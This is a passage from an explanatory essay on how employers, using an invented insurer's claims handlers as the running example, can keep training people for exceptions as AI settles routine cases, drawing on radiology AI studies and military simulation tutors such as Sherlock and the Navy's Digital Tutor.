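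Those reasons may weaken. More than half of the 9,500 are large losses that company rules reserve for a human signature, and the company can change its rules. Without those cases, the insurer would need three or four handlers. The law changes more slowly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions because they are necessary for a contract, the people affected can ask for a human to intervene. Parliament loosened the British version in 2025 but kept that right. These laws can require a human reviewer, but the review is of little use unless that person is trained. An insurer that cared only about compliance might employ a few people to approve whatever the system decides.

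#### More claims

Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. Klein Teeselink gave Singh the example of car factories, where assembly lines made each worker far more productive and employment rose because many more people could afford a car. If handling a claim cost much less, the insurer could sell policies that are too small to be worth selling today, such as cover for a single parcel. If its claims doubled to 800,000 while the settlement rate rose to 97.5 per cent, it would still have 20,000 exceptions and need sixteen handlers.

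This depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and Klein Teeselink acknowledges that economists do not know this for most occupations. People wanted many more cars when cars became cheap, but they may not want many more insurance policies. Small policies would also probably produce simple claims. The possibility of higher demand is a reason for the insurer not to assume that its exceptions will fall in proportion to its system's errors, but it is a weak reason to hire anyone.

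#### The time it takes to rebuild

If the insurer waits to see whether the exceptions remain before it starts training, it will find out too late to replace its handlers. Suppose it waits until January 2031, finds that it still has 20,000 exceptions, and takes on its first trainees. By then it has about nine handlers for sixteen jobs, and none of the trainees qualifies until the end of 2034. By that time it is down to five or six handlers (16 × 0.875⁸ ≈ 5.5), and they have to teach the trainees as well as decide the claims. If it instead trains people and the exceptions disappear, it can stop the course and move the trainees to other work within months.

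That difference is the best argument for training handlers before the insurer knows whether it will need them, but the argument depends on how long training takes. If the course took six months, the insurer could wait for a shortage before training more handlers. Four years is an invented figure, and the real time could be much shorter.

### When training is worth its cost

The insurer can treat training as insurance, paying now to have qualified people in case the system cannot replace them. Suppose each trainee costs £15,000 a year more than their work is worth. Twelve trainees then cost £180,000 a year, and if two qualify each year, each new handler costs £90,000. Suppose also that being short of a handler costs £60,000 a year in agency fees and late payments. Training a replacement takes four years, so the shortage would cost £240,000. Ignoring interest, training is worth the money if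 the chance of needing that handler is above 90,000 ÷ 240,000, or 37.5 per cent.

Each extra handler is less likely to be needed than the one before. The insurer will almost certainly need at least one in 2031, but may well not need sixteen. Suppose it is confident of needing eight, because people will insist on a human decision for most of the 9,500 claims, but sees only a 30 per cent chance of needing sixteen. It should then train for eight. Departures alone will leave it with just over eight handlers at the end of 2031 and about seven a year later, so its first trainees need to start in January 2029 and qualify at the end of 2032. It can therefore reasonably wait two years before it starts training. If it raises its estimate of needing sixteen to 50 per cent, it should start now.

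Waiting does less harm if the insurer keeps a small intake in the meantime. One or two trainees a year would not fill sixteen posts, but they would keep the course in use and let the insurer find out how long training takes and how many people finish, two figures it has had to make up.

Sometimes training handlers is not worth the cost. The insurer already has enough of them if each new model removes exceptions faster than handlers leave, and it has good reason to expect this to continue. A firm that could close the product line, or send its hard cases to a specialist, may not need its own handlers. Hiring qualified people is better than training them if it costs less than £90,000 each, but this works only while other insurers keep training, and each of them has the same reason to stop. Hiring may also become more expensive. Klein Teeselink told Singh that, in early evidence from another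 of his studies, pay rose in jobs where AI took over the easy tasks, because fewer people could do what was left.

Trainees also bear part of the risk. Someone who starts in 2027 gives four years to an occupation that may shrink to a few people. The insurer can reduce that risk by teaching skills that other departments use, such as estimating large losses and explaining a refusal clearly. It should also tell applicants how uncertain the job's future is.

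## Reserving real cases for trainees

Reserved practice means giving people real cases that AI could settle, so that they learn a skill or keep one. An insurer, for example, can give some ordinary claims to trainees instead of its AI system. Pilots fly part of a route by hand to keep up a skill they already have. An employer that wants to build a skill has to choose which cases to reserve, how many, who checks the trainee's decision, and whether the trainee sees the AI's answer before deciding, afterwards or never.

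Suppose each of the insurer's twelve trainees decides 1,500 ordinary claims a year, a fifth of what a junior once settled. Each claim takes 15 minutes instead of ten, because the trainee also writes down reasons and later reads the correction. Together they need 18,000 claims, or 4.7 per cent of the 380,000 that the system would otherwise settle. The work takes 4,500 hours, equal to the annual case-hours of 3.6 qualified handlers. Each trainee spends 375 hours on it, which leaves about 875 for exceptions and other training.

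Nobody knows whether 1,500 claims a year is the right number for each trainee. But if claims handlers learn fastest at the start, as radiologists reading mammograms do, the insurer should give them more claims in the early years. A trainee could decide 2,800 in the first year, then 1,800, 900 and 500, for the same total of 6,000 over four years. Because some trainees drop out, there are more people in the early years than the late ones, so this schedule would raise the number of claims reserved each year to about 20,000.

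### What AI takes off the reading list

Radiology departments face these choices with real patients' images. A British doctor usually spends about five years training as a radiologist, and many training schemes expect trainees to report a set number of plain X-rays each year (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, *Radiology AI training and assessment*, 2025). The trainee takes an image from the department's list and writes a report, which a consultant checks until the trainee passes a local test for reporting alone. The list is made up of the hospital's own patients, so the trainee sees normal and abnormal images in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

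In breast screening, AI has so far removed second readings more than whole cases. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Lund University, which ran the trial, says that in the AI group a risk score decided whether one radiologist or two would read the scan, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Earlier results showed a 44 per cent cut in screen-reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected, as ICT&Health reported in *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the work is counted in readings, it fell from two per woman to about 1.1. Radiologists still saw every scan, including the normal ones. But there are now far fewer second readings, which are fairly safe for trainees because a colleague reads the same scan.

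Software that reports on chest X-rays by itself takes whole cases away from radiologists. Oxipit, which makes such software, claims it can report up to 40 per cent of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit was the first to win European approval for this, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. British hospitals cannot legally use the software that way, because radiation rules require a person to sign off each report. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, wants more evidence on how accurately software identifies normal X-rays, even when a clinician also reviews them.

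Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial model at five NHS hospital sites for a year without letting it affect anyone's care. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20 per cent) as normal. The researchers found 31 clinically significant misses, which they report as 0.05 per cent of all the X-rays. That is one in 400 of the X-rays the model would have taken off the list.

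The effect on trainees would be modest at this level of performance. The published rates imply that about 47 per cent of all the X-rays were abnormal, and that 57 per cent of those left on the list would be. That is within the 50 to 70 per cent that Boutis and colleagues describe as the best mix for residents. The model could recognise only 35 per cent of the normal X-rays, presumably the easiest ones. If a better model cleared 90 per cent of the normal X-rays and still caught 97 per cent of the abnormal ones, nine in ten of the X-rays left for trainees would be abnormal.

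In preventive screening, AI can take over more routine cases before trainees run short of cases to learn from. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at between 1 and 20 per cent, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones. Giving some of these to AI would probably not harm trainees, and might leave them more time for difficult images.

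Agarwal and colleagues are also concerned about emergency work, where AI now detects strokes and bleeding in the brain that a trainee on call at night must be able to recognise alone. Trainees may rarely see such scans without the software's result, even though one British evaluation of stroke software found an error rate of 9 per cent.

### Which cases to hold back

Individual radiologists and trainees have proposed several forms of reserved practice. In October 2025, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether departments should set aside a number of "no-AI" X-rays for trainees, or hide the AI's output from anyone who cannot yet report independently. They left it to local and national bodies to agree on a standard approach. Nash and colleagues suggest that trainees should see selected normal cases on teaching lists, or write second reports on X-rays that AI has already classed as normal.

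Having trainees write second reports on a set of normal X-rays would be easy to organise but would be poor training by itself. At the hospitals Storey and colleagues studied, radiologists had reported 94 per cent of the X-rays in that set as normal. A trainee who knew where the images came from could write "normal" without looking and nearly always be right. The department would have to mix in abnormal images and not tell trainees which set each image came from.

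The insurer could pick its 18,000 claims at random, so that trainees learn how often each kind of claim turns up. The random claims would also serve as an audit, which Nash and colleagues recommend for X-rays because nobody otherwise checks what an autonomous system reports as normal. If 6,000 of the reserved claims were random and the system was wrong on 1 per cent of them, the insurer would expect about 60 errors and could estimate the error rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate would be somewhat low, because errors that the trainee also made would usually go unnoticed.

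But random selection wastes practice on common claims. If 40 per cent of ordinary claims were for phones and windscreens, a trainee given 1,500 random claims would get about 600 of that kind. The insurer can avoid this by stratifying, which means sorting claims by type and fixing how many of each a trainee gets. It might assign 100 phone and windscreen claims and divide the other 1,400 among water damage, storms, theft and small fires.

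The insurer could also choose claims for their teaching value, such as those the system was least sure about or honest ones that look suspicious. In radiology, software can already tailor a trainee's worklist to what the trainee has seen before, according to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*. The insurer's system could likewise send more storm claims to a trainee who has had few.

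Both stratified and hand-picked claims give a false picture of how common each kind of claim is. Like the Maastricht students who practised mostly on abnormal X-rays, a trainee who sees mostly tricky claims may start to find problems where there are none. A reasonable mix for one trainee would be 500 random claims, 600 stratified and 400 chosen for teaching value, all in one queue without labels. Every few months, the trainer should tell trainees what the real proportions are.

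### Whether the trainee or the AI answers first

Radiologists already use AI at different stages of reading an image. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes second readers, which show their findings after the radiologist has read the image; concurrent readers, which show them during the reading; and first readers, which pick out candidates for the radiologist to judge. A common recommendation is for the person to go first. In TIME, clinicians who had tested a tool for reading MRI scans advised radiologists to read each scan carefully and then use the tool as a second opinion.

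Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First*, compared the two orders in a study of 19 experienced veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their answers.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 doctors on written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its view with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first. Those 43 scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis.

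| Study | Measure | AI shown first | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| | Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| | Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| | Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Everett and colleagues | Overall score | 85% | 82% |

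Seeing the AI's answer first made the radiologists more likely to follow it, whether or not it was right. The effect on overall accuracy was tiny in Fogliato's study and could easily be chance in Everett's, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would matter most to a patient. The AI in both studies was usually better than the people, so following it more tended to help. Exception handlers often work on cases where the AI is not better. The four-point advantage for answering first might matter there, although with so few radiologists it could also be chance.

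Answering first added little time. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image in either order, and the doctors took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that could be due to chance.

These experiments also show two practical problems with answering first. Fogliato's radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Trainees who have committed to an answer may not reconsider it, and if they don't, they learn little from the correction. In Everett's trial, the doctor influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. If the insurer's system receives a trainee's answer before giving its own, it may agree with a mistake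 instead of correcting it.

Neither experiment tested people later without AI, so neither can show which order teaches more. *Tool and Trainer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a teaching hospital in China that included such a test. A total of 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned novices to have AI help during training, during the diagnosis task, during both or during neither. Novices who had AI during training were more accurate afterwards, even when they worked unaided. In the second, novices who had AI help in an early round of the task did better in a later round without it.

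This is good evidence against a blanket ban on showing AI answers to beginners. The researchers' explanation is that a complete beginner doesn't know where to look, so early unguided practice teaches little, while a scan with the important features marked works as a solved example. This fits the cover-letter experiments, in which people learned from seeing a good letter. But novices who had AI during training tended to make the same mistakes as one another, more than those who had it only during the task. This is a serious drawback for exception handlers, because a second opinion from another handler is useful only if the two make different mistakes.

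As in the Turkish school, good results with AI are a poor guide to how much trainees have learned. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers found 69 per cent of aneurysms (weak bulges in blood vessels) without AI and all of them with it. They correctly cleared 81 per cent of healthy patients without AI and 66 per cent with it, though that drop could be due to chance.

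The insurer could therefore let trainees spend their first weeks studying a few hundred claims with the answers visible. After that, they should decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, which the system should store before the trainee opens the file. When the two differ, the trainee should explain in a sentence why they are keeping or changing their decision. Hiding the system's answers throughout training, as Agarwal and colleagues consider, would protect independence better, but trainees would never learn how the system tends to go wrong.

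### Who checks the trainee's decision

Checking every reserved claim for five minutes would take 1,500 hours a year, more than a single handler's entire case time. Using the stored answers to decide which claims to check would take much less time. If the trainee and the system differ noticeably on 15 per cent of claims, a handler could spend ten minutes on each of those 2,700 claims, and five minutes on one in twenty of the rest in case both made the same mistake. That would take about 510 hours.

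McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* calls this arrangement the answer-key model. The employee attempts the task, the AI marks the attempt, and a manager discusses the differences with the employee. In McKinsey's example, a real estate firm's AI agent wrote more thorough market assessments than a junior could, but the firm still had juniors walk the neighbourhoods, study the traffic and write their own assessments by hand before comparing them with the agent's. McKinsey warns that this kind of work can overwhelm beginners, which is another reason to start them on solved examples.

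McKinsey's claims about evidence need more care. It writes that doctors who had to compare their reasoning with the AI's did better "in future situations". Everett's trial closely matches the workflow McKinsey describes, but it measured doctors only while they had the AI's help. McKinsey also suggests that a narrowing gap between the trainee's answers and the AI's is direct evidence of growing judgement, but it could equally show that the trainee has learned to predict the AI, mistakes included. A better measure for the insurer would be the number of times the handler sided with the trainee over the AI.

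In software, the best-known proposal gives more of the checking to people. Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior managers at Microsoft, argue in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that AI agents make senior engineers much faster but slow juniors down, because juniors can't yet tell when the agent is wrong. In one of their examples, a program crashed because two of its parts interfered with each other when their timing happened to clash. The agent inserted a short delay, which could stop the crash in tests without fixing the fault, and a junior might well accept it as a repair.

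They argue that employers should keep hiring juniors, accept that the juniors will at first reduce the team's output, and pair them with preceptors. A preceptor is an experienced engineer, trained to teach, who looks after three to five juniors for at least a year on a real product. According to LeadDev, Hanselman took the idea from his wife's hospital training as a nurse. Juniors would join in the prompting, debugging and reviewing and ask why the agent's output fails, while preceptors would explain judgements they normally make without comment. The coding assistant would have a mode for juniors that asks questions before it writes any code, and preceptors could read the juniors' conversations with it.

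Russinovich and Hanselman propose including juniors in work that a senior and an AI agent are doing together, rather than setting tasks aside for them. This should suit the insurer's exceptions, where a newcomer gains more from hearing a handler reason aloud than from working alone. It would be a poor substitute for deciding ordinary claims, since most of Beane's residents fell behind even though they had experts to watch. The proposal is also untested. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece and reports no results from such a programme.

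If each preceptor took three to five trainees, the insurer would need three or four preceptors among its sixteen handlers. Each would spend about 130 to 170 of the 510 hours of checking a year. Reading conversations and talking to trainees would take more time, so the insurer should give preceptors fewer exceptions.

### What it costs the customer

A customer whose claim goes to a trainee may wait three days for money that the system would have sent overnight. A patient whose scan goes to a trainee could have a cancer missed. In the final MASAI results (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*), the AI-supported programme found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading by two radiologists. Both programmes correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.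 On those figures, keeping scans away from AI would mean missing about seven more cancers in every hundred. Agarwal and colleagues raise this problem about their own suggestion of "no-AI" X-rays.

Hiding the AI's answer from the trainee avoids most of the harm if someone else checks it before the patient or customer gets a result. At the insurer, when the trainee and the system differ noticeably on a claim, a handler decides it before the customer hears. Most customers should then get a decision at least as good as the system's, and a few will get a better one because the trainee caught an error. Customers still wait longer, so the insurer should leave out urgent claims, such as one for a broken boiler in January.

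Customers should also know about the arrangement and be able to decline it, though some may prefer it. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists in which 80 per cent of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5 per cent endorsed AI that works autonomously. They also expect that hospitals using autonomous reporting would have to let patients opt out. Those patients' X-rays would give trainees real cases without burdening anyone further, although people who opt out may not be typical.

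Fairness depends on how the insurer chooses the claims. Random selection spreads the delays evenly. If the insurer instead chooses claims for their teaching value, the same sorts of people could wait longer year after year, because honest claims that look suspicious tend to come from similar customers, such as those who have just moved house or who pay builders in cash. The insurer could limit each household to one reserved claim a year and check whether any group of customers is getting more than its share.

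### Practice that feels artificial

Trainees will know that the system has already worked out an answer and that a handler will see any disagreement. Some will take less care, and some will ask a chatbot, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. The obvious remedy is to make trainees responsible for the claim, so that they ring the customer, ask for any missing photographs, sign the letter and hear about it if the customer complains. This responsibility is also the main reason to use live claims. Giving trainees copies of claims that the system has already paid would delay no one, but they couldn't ring a customer or plumber about a closed claim.

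Martin, in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers*, argues that much of what junior lawyers did was "busy work that pretends to be training". He would have them build and supervise AI systems and learn to check their output. He is right about some of the work, such as copying figures between forms, which the insurer has no reason to reserve for trainees. But he also warns of firms that ask juniors to double-check AI without teaching them how, and of firms that remove the work that taught judgement without replacing it. Someone who has never priced a kitchen is badly placed to check an AI's estimate for one, so supervising the system may suit a second-year trainee better than a newcomer.

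### Protecting the quota

Reserved claims are likely to be among the first things a manager cuts to save money. Halving the quota would immediately free 2,250 hours of trainee time, the equivalent of 1.8 handlers, but the harm would appear only years later, when poorly prepared trainees qualified. The temptation would be stronger after a big storm, because customers would be waiting and the system could settle the reserved claims in minutes.

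The insurer can make the quota harder to cut quietly by building it into the software that distributes claims, so that reducing it takes a deliberate change. It can also justify keeping the random claims by their use in auditing. If trainees stop getting them, the insurer loses its estimate of how often its system is wrong, which its finance director probably wants regardless of training. The stratified and hand-picked claims have no second use, so they need a rule, for example that only someone outside the claims department can reduce them. A yearly quota would work better than a monthly one, because the department could send every claim to the system in the week after a storm and make up the missed practice in a quiet month.

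## Practising rare cases in simulation

Reserved practice can only use cases that arrive, and some kinds of exception rarely do. Suppose one exception in 1,000 at the invented insurer involves damage to the customer's house from a neighbour's building work. That makes 20 such claims a year among 20,000 exceptions, or 1.25 for each of the sixteen handlers. If the claims arrive at random, a given handler has a 29 per cent chance (e^−1.25) of getting none in a year, and would need sixteen years on average to see 20. If a type makes up one exception in 10,000, a trainee who took a full handler's share would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in four years of training.

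The insurer could send all the building-work claims to its trainees, but twelve trainees would get fewer than two each. Mistakes on these claims are also expensive, and trainees might not find out about them for a year, until the neighbour's insurer accepts or disputes liability.

Old files don't run out in this way. If these claims were about as common in the past, the insurer has some 200 from the last ten years, and every trainee can decide as many of them as the timetable allows. Working through old files is a form of simulated practice, which uses replayed or constructed cases and has no real consequences. The fullest evidence on whether simulated practice can replace years of waiting for rare cases comes from two American military projects, one on aircraft electronics and the other on ships' computer networks.

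### Faults in the test station

When ground crew suspect a fault in one of an F-15 fighter's electronic units, they send the unit to a repair shop. Technicians there connect it to a test station, a large machine that feeds the unit the signals it would receive in the aircraft and measures its response. If the test fails, the fault may be in the unit, the connecting equipment or the station itself. Technicians must be able to repair the station, though it seldom breaks down and very little of what it does is visible. Faults occur at random, so nobody can arrange for apprentices to work on easy ones before hard ones.

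Air Force researchers and the University of Pittsburgh built Sherlock to supply those faults. A trainee sees the station and a unit that has failed a test on a computer screen, and has to find the cause by running tests, measuring voltage or resistance and swapping components, as in the shop. The problems get harder in a planned order. Trainees can ask for coaching, which decreases as they progress. Sherlock also shortens the routine steps that take up much of the time in a real shop, and mistakes do no damage.

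The second version, Sherlock 2, added a review after each problem. Trainees watch a replay of their own steps and compare them with a master technician's solution, which includes the reasons for each action. They then judge their own work against principles of good troubleshooting, and the program compares that judgement with its own assessment. Gott, who led the evaluation, believes the review adds considerable value, but the experiment did not test the review separately.

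The best-known claim about Sherlock is that 20 to 25 hours of training improved performance on difficult and rare faults about as much as four years on the job. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) repeats it from earlier assessments. The claim is plausible because technicians meet few such faults in four years, so 25 hours spent only on them might well include more. It applies only to these faults and does not mean that 25 hours of training can replace four years of work in general.

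The 1995 paper by Gott reports a controlled experiment with Sherlock 2 at three air bases. It compared 18 technicians who trained on the system with 23 who did not, and the 41 averaged 33 months in the job. Thirteen master technicians, who averaged more than ten years' experience, took the same tests. In the main tests, people thought aloud as they worked out how to find a fault, so examiners could follow their reasoning without tying up a real station. One problem involved unfamiliar equipment that the researchers called Frankenstation.

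| Average score | Trained on Sherlock | Not trained | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First think-aloud problem | 95 | 59 | 85 |
| Second think-aloud problem | 91 | 58 | 86 |
| Written test | 87 | 75 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, think-aloud | 82 | 55 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar equipment, written | 80 | 72 | 88 |

On the equipment they had practised with, the trained technicians did at least as well as people with more than three times their experience. On unfamiliar equipment the masters did better, but training closed three-quarters of the gap between them and the untrained technicians in the think-aloud test (27 of 36 points). This is the most useful result for anyone training exception handlers, because it shows that the skill transferred to cases unlike those in the practice set.

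The untrained technicians' scores on the first two problems also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 37 points, compared with 5 and 7 for the trained group. That would make sense if what people learned in the shop depended on which faults came up while they were there.

The trained technicians took about as many steps as the others but investigated fewer components, swapped far fewer parts, and took more voltage measurements, which are harder to make and interpret. According to Gott, technicians swap parts when they have no productive action left to take. The insurer's equivalent may be a handler who orders another assessor's report to put off a decision.

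Each think-aloud score is based on a single problem, and the laboratory that helped build Sherlock also tested it. A more important limit for the insurer is that the trained technicians had already spent nearly three years in repair shops, so they knew what a normal test looked like. The experiment shows that simulation can add rare cases to experience of ordinary work, but not that it can replace that experience.

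### Sixteen weeks against nine years

A later project did start with beginners. In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began work on the Digital Tutor, a computer-taught course for the Navy's network technicians. About 2,000 recruits a year qualified for that job, yet ships' crews still referred some 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts ashore. DARPA wanted to teach recruits in 16 weeks the skills that technicians normally gained over years at sea.

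The developers asked the fleet's most respected technicians which problems had taught them most. They then auditioned civilian experts in half-hour lessons, chose 24, and had them teach 15 new sailors, mostly one to one, for 16 weeks. The developers recorded the lessons and used the recordings to design software that copied what the best tutors did. According to Fletcher and Morrison, finding the tutors and running this first course took about half the money.

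Sailors on the finished course read a short explanation and then solve problems on the same software that ships use, while the program tracks what they do. It never gives the answer or a direct hint. A sailor who gets stuck has to review what they know and explain why something did or did not happen. The program also questions correct answers and leaves careless mistakes for the sailor to discover. Anyone who finishes a topic early gets harder problems instead of moving on. Sailors spent six hours a day on the course, followed by two hours of study with a Navy instructor.

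In spring 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fletcher works, tested 12 graduates against 12 sailors from a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.1 to 9.6 years at sea (published figures differ). In the main exercise, teams of three spent two and a half days repairing network faults drawn from a database of 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore.

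| Result | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | About nine years at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Unnecessary steps, per problem | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The harmful changes matter because technicians cause about a fifth of the fleet's faults while trying to fix something else. Only the Digital Tutor teams attempted the five hardest problems, and they solved three of them.

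Fletcher and Morrison put the overall advantage at 4.19 standard deviations over the experienced technicians and 7.98 over the classroom group. Effects in education are rarely as large as one standard deviation. These figures are so high partly because they are based on the total scores of four teams in each group, and totals over many problems vary much less than scores on single problems. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) analyses the same exercise problem by problem and reports advantages of 0.74 and 1.03. These are still large effects, and they are a better guide to the advantage to expect on a single fault.

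With 12 people in each group, some of the other differences could be chance, including those in the teams' average number of harmful changes and the Digital Tutor graduates' poor result on security. The way people were chosen mostly did not disadvantage the comparison groups. The classroom group was the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, and it had slightly higher scores on the military's general ability test. Commanders had picked the experienced technicians as especially capable.

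The choice of problems may have favoured the graduates, however. The database held only faults that technicians on a ship had failed to fix, so the test left out the problems that experienced people usually fix themselves. Those are the right faults for a Navy that wants to send fewer of them ashore, and the same kind of test would suit an insurer that wants people for exceptions. But the result doesn't mean that 16 weeks of training prepare people better than nine years at sea for the whole job. Ships also use a fairly standard set of systems, and the experts who shaped the course worked on them. A claims department handles a wider variety of problems, which its experts will find harder to cover.

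The tutor who was to teach security had to leave soon after the first course began, so the Navy covered much of the topic with lectures. Graduates did no better on security than the classroom group, and the experienced technicians did better than both groups. One topic is not much evidence, but the result fits Bainbridge's view that people learn little from explanations without suitable exercises.

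The first group of sailors, whom human experts taught for 15 of the 16 weeks, also solved 95 per cent of the faults they attempted, compared with 77 per cent for experienced technicians. On the parts of the knowledge test that both groups of sailors took, the computer-taught group scored somewhat higher than the human-taught group, but the difference could be due to chance. The benefit therefore seems to come from hard problems and close questioning, whether a person or a computer provides them.

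### Why such tutors did not spread

The Digital Tutor cost $35.5 million to develop. Spread over ten years of Navy recruits, that would be about $1,800 a person. The insurer starts four trainees a year, so over ten years the same sum would be nearly $900,000 each. A small employer would do better to copy the first version of the course, in which experts sat beside the learners.

Funding the tutor was awkward even for the Navy. Fletcher and Morrison point out that the cost of a tutor comes at the start, while the return comes gradually and often goes to a different part of the organisation, in this case the ships rather than the school that pays. Fletcher and Casebeer cite an estimate that the course could save the Navy more than $1.3 billion over 12 years by replacing on-the-job training. That estimate dates from 2010, two years before the final test, and assumes that graduates start with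 the equivalent of seven years' experience.

These systems are also hard to build. Earlier computer teaching led everyone through fixed screens and needed only someone who knew the subject. A tutor that follows each learner's own route to a solution has also needed expert programmers and people skilled in one-to-one teaching, and most training departments have neither.

Most such programs do less well. Fletcher (2018), in *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring*, reports an average gain of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 digital tutors, which is good but unlikely to persuade a manager to replace classroom training.

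The Department of Veterans Affairs ran a civilian version, an 18-week course for 100 military veterans. Of these, 97 finished, and nearly all who looked for work found it, with offers averaging $65,000 a year. But the project had no comparison group, and these veterans might have found good jobs without the course. They came from 2,408 people who registered an interest, of whom only 837 completed an application that Fletcher and Casebeer call a test of grit in itself.

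Looking back in 2018, Fletcher wrote that how best to move the technology from the laboratory into the field "remains undetermined".

### Simulated customers and opponents

Language was one of the Digital Tutor's main limits. It could interpret answers phrased in the narrow vocabulary of computer networks, and it called in a human when it couldn't interpret one. Fletcher and Morrison thought fully conversational tutoring would come but was not yet within reach. Large language models now hold such conversations cheaply. A trainer can give a model the facts of an old claim and have it play the customer, the plumber or the neighbour's solicitor. Insistent customers are common at the insurer, but a trainee can't make practice mistakes on real ones. Some conversations are also rare, such as telling a bereaved family that the policy had lapsed.

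Shaikh and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of practice with Rehearsal, a program that simulates an argument and lets the user try different replies. Of the 40 participants, some practised with the program and the others had a lecture on the same theory of conflict. Everyone then argued with a person working for the researchers, without help from AI. Those who had practised used 67 per cent fewer of the competitive tactics that make a conflict worse, and twice as many cooperative ones. The study was small but, unlike most tests of AI training, it measured behaviour with a real person.

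Practice without feedback may teach little, though. Ryan Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with an AI patient, with or without AI feedback on their replies. Those who got feedback became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who only practised did not improve, and their use of empathy got worse. An employer that has trainees practise with a chatbot customer but gives them no feedback may likewise see no improvement.

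Chess computers went on sale in the 1970s and reached different players at different times, which let Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka study their effect in *Training with AI* (2023). Access to a computer improved players' results because it replaced scarce human practice partners. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. The insurer could have a similar problem if its simulated fraudsters all lie the way a language model predicts people lie. Experienced handlers should therefore write down how real customers behaved in such claims, and compare the simulated conversations with recordings of real ones.

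Large employers have adopted simulated practice faster than researchers have tested it. Bank of America said in 2025 that its staff had completed more than a million practice simulations in the previous year, and that many of them reported giving better and more consistent service as a result. Staff may be wrong about the effect, as the Turkish students were when they overestimated how much they had learned.

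### Making the cases

A generative model can produce the conversation with little work, but somebody still has to decide what happened in the case and what a good handler would have done. Suppose the insurer picks 24 rare types of exception and prepares five cases of each from old files. If each case takes an experienced handler ten hours to prepare, the 120 cases take 1,200 hours, almost a full year of one handler's case time. A trainee who worked through each case twice over four years, an hour each time, would spend 60 hours a year on them. Preparing the cases takes far less work than building a digital tutor, and it makes use of the interviews in which handlers explained their decisions to one another.

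#### How realistic to make them

Sherlock used pictures of a test station, and the Digital Tutor used real Navy software running on real and virtual machines. Both worked, so exact physical likeness does not seem essential. Both also let trainees take any reasonable step, including one that turned out to be useless, and see the result. A claim file on a screen can do the same if the plumber's answer appears only when the trainee thinks to ring him.

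The file should also look as it did on the day it arrived, with photographs still missing and irrelevant letters left in. Tidying it would teach trainees that every detail matters, which is untrue of real claims. Trainees should also see the AI system's assessment of the claim, especially when it was confident but wrong. Handlers see suspected system errors regularly, but a particular kind of error may be as rare as a sinkhole claim.

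Simulations will always lack some of the pressures of the real job. Fletcher and Morrison note that a sailor in a classroom isn't on a rolling ship with other duties. Likewise, a trainee working on one simulated claim doesn't have forty others waiting. The insurer could occasionally set trainees several cases at once with a deadline, though time pressure matters less at a claims desk than in a cockpit.

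#### Which cases to include

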